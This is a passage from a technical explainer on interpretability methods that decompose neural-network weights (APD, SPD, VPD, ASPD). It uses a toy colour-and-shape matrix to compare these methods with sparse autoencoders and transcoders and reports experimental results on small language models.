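2. The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Removing the components it doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

Braun and colleagues gave the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The relevant weights might be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but they could still form a single component. Removing that component should change the output only on texts where the network uses the fact.

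They also suggested redefining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular component. A property such as "cat or car" or "red square" would then count as a feature only if the network had weights dedicated to it. Braun and colleagues expected this to also explain some of the geometry that SAEs find. They argued that the Einstein latent points partly in the direction of physics because the network applies its physics-related components to activations along that direction.

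The simplest component is a rank-one matrix with one read direction v and one write direction u. Given an activation h, it outputs (v · h)u. Because v · h is linear in h, the component can't pick out red squares exactly in an additive layer, whereas an SAE's encoder can switch a "red square" latent off for the other objects.

### A matrix that reads colour and shape

We can work out what the requirements select for a small matrix. In the layer where "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" have perpendicular directions of length one, a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0). Four neurons read the layer, one for each factor value. Their weight matrix W has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so their outputs for a red square are also (1, 0, 1, 0).

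The product split puts each neuron's weights in a separate component. On a red square, the "red" component outputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and the "square" component outputs (0, 0, 1, 0). The "blue" and "circle" components output zero, so we can remove either or both, and the model needs only the other two.

To get composed components that also add up to W, we can make the "red square" component from half of the "red" component and half of the "square" component, and do the same for the other three combinations. Each product component then appears twice at half strength, so the sum is W. But on a red square, the "red square" component supplies only (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). The rest of the red comes from the "red circle" component, and the rest of the square comes from the "blue square" component. Handling a red square therefore takes three components, each more complicated than a rank-one matrix.

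We could try to avoid this by making each composed component strong enough to work alone. Suppose the "red square" component reads along (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and writes (1, 0, 1, 0), so it gives the full output on a red square. On that input, the four composed components together give (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5), so we add a fifth component that subtracts 0.5 from every neuron. The five components sum to W again, and the output on a red square is still correct if we switch off every component except "red square".

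The third requirement rules out this trick. If we leave the "red circle" component on as well, the output becomes (1.5, 0, 1, 0.5), which is wrong for two of the four neurons. The "red circle", "blue square" and correction components cancel one another when all three are present. Because we can remove them together but not separately, all three count as needed.

| How we split W | Components needed on a red square if we switch off all the others together | Components needed if we can remove the others in any combination |
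|---|---|---|
| Four product components | 2 | 2 |
| Four composed components at half strength | 3 | 3 |
| Four composed components at full strength, plus a correction | 1 | 4 |

The composed description meets the requirements better if the four neurons are replaced with one that has weights (1, 0, 1, 0) and a bias of −1, even though the activations are the same. This neuron responds only to red squares. Its weights form a single rank-one component that reads along "red" plus "square". The model needs this component only on red squares, because the neuron is off for the other objects with or without it. If the component were split into "red" and "square", the model would need two components on a red square instead of one.

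Parameter decomposition also avoids the double counting that arose with animals and attributes. Its components have to add up to the weights, not the activation, so one component can read "elephant" while another reads "size".

Layers are harder to decompose when many neurons respond to combinations of features and many others respond to single features. Suppose there are 10 colours and 10 shapes, with a conjunctive neuron for each of the 100 combinations. If each neuron has its own component, the model needs one component per picture. If each colour and each shape has its own component instead (the product split), it needs two. Adding 20 separate neurons, one for each colour and shape, raises the first number to three and leaves the second at two, so the product split now needs fewer components per picture. Its "red" component writes to the red neuron and to all ten conjunctive neurons for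 red things. This is a correct split of the weights, but none of its 20 read directions is "red square", even though 100 neurons respond to combinations. To find the combinations, a researcher would have to study how the components interact at each neuron.

### From attribution to adversarial removal

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), runs the model once and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the model again with only the k components that have the highest estimates, and trains them to reproduce the original output. Further penalties make the components add up to the weights and keep each one simple. Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. It found one component for each feature in the toy model of superposition, and one for each function in a network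 that used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions.

APD was impractical for anything larger. Every component was as big as the whole network, the researcher had to guess k in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing something. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced all three parts of the method. Their version, SPD, uses rank-one components that each belong to a single weight matrix. A small auxiliary network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every component on every input, and training multiplies the component by

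g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always stays at full strength. One with g = 0 can end up at any strength, so the output will change unless the model really doesn't need it. A penalty pushes every g towards zero. SPD thus tests the third requirement by sampling, since nobody could try every combination.

One of their experiments is similar to our matrix example. They took a network that stores five features in two dimensions and inserted a matrix that passes the two-dimensional activations on unchanged. SPD split the matrix before it into five components, one for each feature, and the inserted matrix into two. A transcoder could describe the inserted matrix with five latents or many more, and would get sparser as latents were added. Adding parameter components doesn't bring the same gain in sparsity. If the five features form a pentagon, five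 components along their directions, each at 40% of full strength, add up to the matrix, but then all five contribute on every input.

A second experiment gave a less clear result. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, APD had split the output matrix into 100 components, roughly one for each function. SPD split it into 50 that were always active together, and so amounted to one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues had not been sure beforehand which decomposition was right, but concluded that APD had been run with a poor value of k. However, SPD also split the matrix into about 100 components when they set the importance penalty too high. They later found that this splitting largely disappeared once they stopped components from having negative strength during training. So even in a tiny network, the settings can determine how finely the method divides the weights.

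SPD's random sampling also missed rare but serious failures. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which adds an optimiser that searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most. Without this step, removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded components made the model perform worse than random guessing.

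VPD's other main change is a penalty on components that the model needs often. Some rank-one components seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether v · h was positive or negative. In our two-dimensional layer, a component that reads x has a positive v · h for red and a negative one for blue. The new penalty is larger for one component that the model needs half the time than for two components combined that it needs a quarter of the time each.

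The penalty also breaks a tie in the matrix example between the product split and a split that describes every object as a blue circle plus changes. The second split has one component that always writes "blue" and "circle", one that changes blue to red, one that changes circle to square, and a leftover component that outputs zero on all four objects and makes the sum exact. The model needs between one and three of these components per picture, and the average is two, the same as for the product split. The penalty favours the product split because the other split needs its "blue circle" component on every picture.

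### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and neuron matrices into 38,912 components. At the end of training, 9,972 of these were still live, meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million. The model needed about 205 of the live components, or 2.1%, at each position in a text.

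The reconstruction was far from perfect. The original model had a loss of 2.71. With only the needed components switched on, the loss was 2.94, about what the model had reached after 12% of its training. With random partial removals, the loss was 2.84, which corresponds to 27% of training.

To test for feature splitting, the researchers trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of components. The number of components that the model used at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. The matrix example would lead us to expect this difference, because a transcoder can always add narrower latents, while extra parameter components must still add up to the same weights.

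The researchers also compared the directions. In a transcoder with 4,000 latents, 57% of the latents matched more than one latent in a transcoder with 32,000. For VPD, the figure was 2.7%. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because VPD's directions vary a lot between runs. When the researchers changed only the random seed, a component's write direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with its closest counterpart, below the 0.5 threshold for a match. Many components therefore had no match, and few could have had two. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 on the same measure. VPD may therefore find a stable number of components but not the same components each time.

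End-to-end training caused a different problem for the transcoders. The researchers trained some to reproduce the model's output, giving each one the original activations from the previous layer. At best, these raised the loss by only 0.18. When each transcoder received activations that contained the earlier transcoders' errors, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 under both conditions. A dictionary can thus learn to produce the right final output under one set of conditions without copying what each layer does, which is a reason to be cautious about end-to-end SAEs too.

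Some of VPD's components look like product variables that the model combines later. In one attention layer, one component responded to forms of the verb "to be" and another to the word "it". An attention head takes the dot product of a query from one position and a key from another. These two components supplied a query and a key, so the weights processed the two words separately and the attention score combined them to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

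Other components read combinations that an earlier step had computed. One responded to a colon or similar character at the start of an emoticon, but hardly at all to the same characters elsewhere. The researchers changed its write direction so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They had picked this case because the model had a few components devoted to emoticons.

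### How much removal should a component survive?

VPD falls well short of the third requirement in adversarial tests. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for harmful combinations of components that VPD marks as unneeded, and measured the change in the model's output probabilities as a KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some of these combinations therefore change the output completely.

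Perfect robustness is an unrealistic requirement because, in superposition, unused components still add a little interference. Suppose 50 unused components each add 0.01 to a neuron's input and another 50 each add −0.01. The total is zero, but if an optimiser removes only the negative ones, it becomes 0.5. The researchers wanted to catch faults that affect many inputs rather than this kind of noise, so they made the optimiser use the same pattern of removals for a whole batch of texts. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but suggest that it should cover the edits people are likely to make in practice.

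For coloured shapes, moderate robustness may be enough. Leaving on just one of the full-strength composed components changed a neuron's output from 1 to 1.5, and random removals would detect an error that large without an adversarial search. VPD's failure after 320 steps therefore does not suggest that it has found composed components this crude, but it does mean that a component's label may be wrong in less obvious ways.

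Whether a circuit is sufficient can depend on how the other components are removed, as a circuit for closing angle brackets shows. When the researchers switched off everything else together, 14 components were enough to predict the closing bracket, but the same 14 failed completely under adversarial removal. When the researchers used adversarial removal to select a circuit for a slightly shorter version of the text, the circuit contained 162 components. The small circuit is easier to read, but it leaves out most of what the prediction depends on.

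### Which description should be short?

VPD looks for a short description of the weights that the model needs on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this is only a proxy for what they want, a short description of the computation. A rank-one matrix is itself simple, but it may take part in complicated interactions when its output reaches a neuron. They say they have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is, and no reason to think their penalties are the best ones.

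Their graphs also show how strongly one component influences another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. This matters for the layer with 100 conjunctive neurons and 20 separate ones, because the shortest description of its weights uses colours and shapes as features and treats the combinations as something the neurons compute.

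The choice of description comes up again when the researchers group rank-one components into larger ones. They imagine sending an account of the model's computation to two kinds of recipient. Someone who receives the whole dataset needs the list of groups only once, and after that just the names of the groups that each input uses. Someone who receives a single input needs the matrices themselves. A number α sets how much the second kind of recipient matters. If the model needs two components equally often, the procedure merges them when

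α < (p / (1 − p)) × log₂(k) / 2

where k is the number of groups and p is the probability that the model needs one component given that it needs the other.

Suppose a model has 10,000 groups, including a "red" component and a "square" component. With two equally common colours and two equally common shapes, p is 0.5, and the procedure merges the two components if α is below about 6.6. With ten colours and ten shapes, p is 0.1, and it merges them only if α is below about 0.7. The merged group would count as needed for every input that is red or square. So the grouping depends partly on how often colours and shapes occur together in the data, even if the weights stay the same. The researchers did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis because most single components were already interpretable.

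### Tying components to activation features

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai argued in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that activations can help to choose between them, because they show what information is present when the model uses a component. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns a single sparse code for both activations and weights. Each latent has a direction that helps to rebuild the activations, as in an SAE, and switches one rank-one component on or off. The active components have to reproduce the weight matrix's output. This target is local, so training doesn't have to backpropagate through all the later layers, which makes large models easier to handle.

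The researchers compared ASPD with VPD and a transcoder on one matrix from each of three language models. For the intruder score, they showed a language model four texts that activated a component and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.2. For the edit score, they removed the components most closely tied to a chosen SAE latent and measured how well the change was confined to that latent, relative to removing the same number of random components. A score of 1 is no better than random.

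| Model | Intruder score: ASPD | Intruder score: transcoder | Intruder score: VPD | Edit score: ASPD | Edit score: transcoder | Edit score: VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

VPD did badly, and it stayed near chance on the two larger models even when the researchers ignored its weakest importances or gave it the local target too. This is good evidence that VPD does not yet work well on single matrices from larger models, at least without more tuning. On its own small language model, VPD's intruder scores had been comparable to transcoders' scores.

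Neither score tests whether a decomposition matches how the weights read the activations. A "red square" component can get a perfect intruder score because red squares are easy to tell from other objects. The edit score depends on an SAE that the researchers trained on the matrix's output. If that SAE has composed latents, the score favors composed components.

ASPD also drops the two requirements that ruled out composed components in the matrix example. Its components don't have to add up to the original weights, and it doesn't test what happens when unneeded components stay on. Cao and colleagues tried adding both requirements to the methods they compared, but left them out because the effects on the methods' scores were mixed or negative.

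Without those requirements, the original ambiguity returns. Suppose ASPD decomposes our matrix W, with its four separate neurons, and can use an average of one component per picture. A composed code rebuilds the activations and the neurons' outputs exactly, because only the "red square" component is on for a red square and it can supply the whole output. The product code needs two components per picture, so ASPD would produce the composed one. If ASPD can use two per picture, both codes are exact and the loss doesn't favour the one that matches the neurons.

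The read direction of a composed component can also be misleading. The "red square" component is on only for red squares, so its read direction only has to give 1 on (1, 0, 1, 0). Reading along "red", along "square", or along half of each gives 1, and the loss is the same in all three cases. As with ordinary SAEs, the composed code would lose its advantage if the strengths of colour and shape varied independently.

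Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their method, which explains the resemblance. ASPD uses more than one layer's activations because it has to reproduce the matrix's output, but the transcoder that turned two separate neurons into three conjunctive latents also uses more than one layer's activations.

ASPD's components can still help researchers find mechanisms to test by other means. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and looked for the known circuit that completes sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right name. In one attention head, they found a component that responds to names and another that responds to the words following names. Removing both from the weights suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. This edit changes the model's own weights, so its effect is stronger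 evidence about how the head works than either score in the table.
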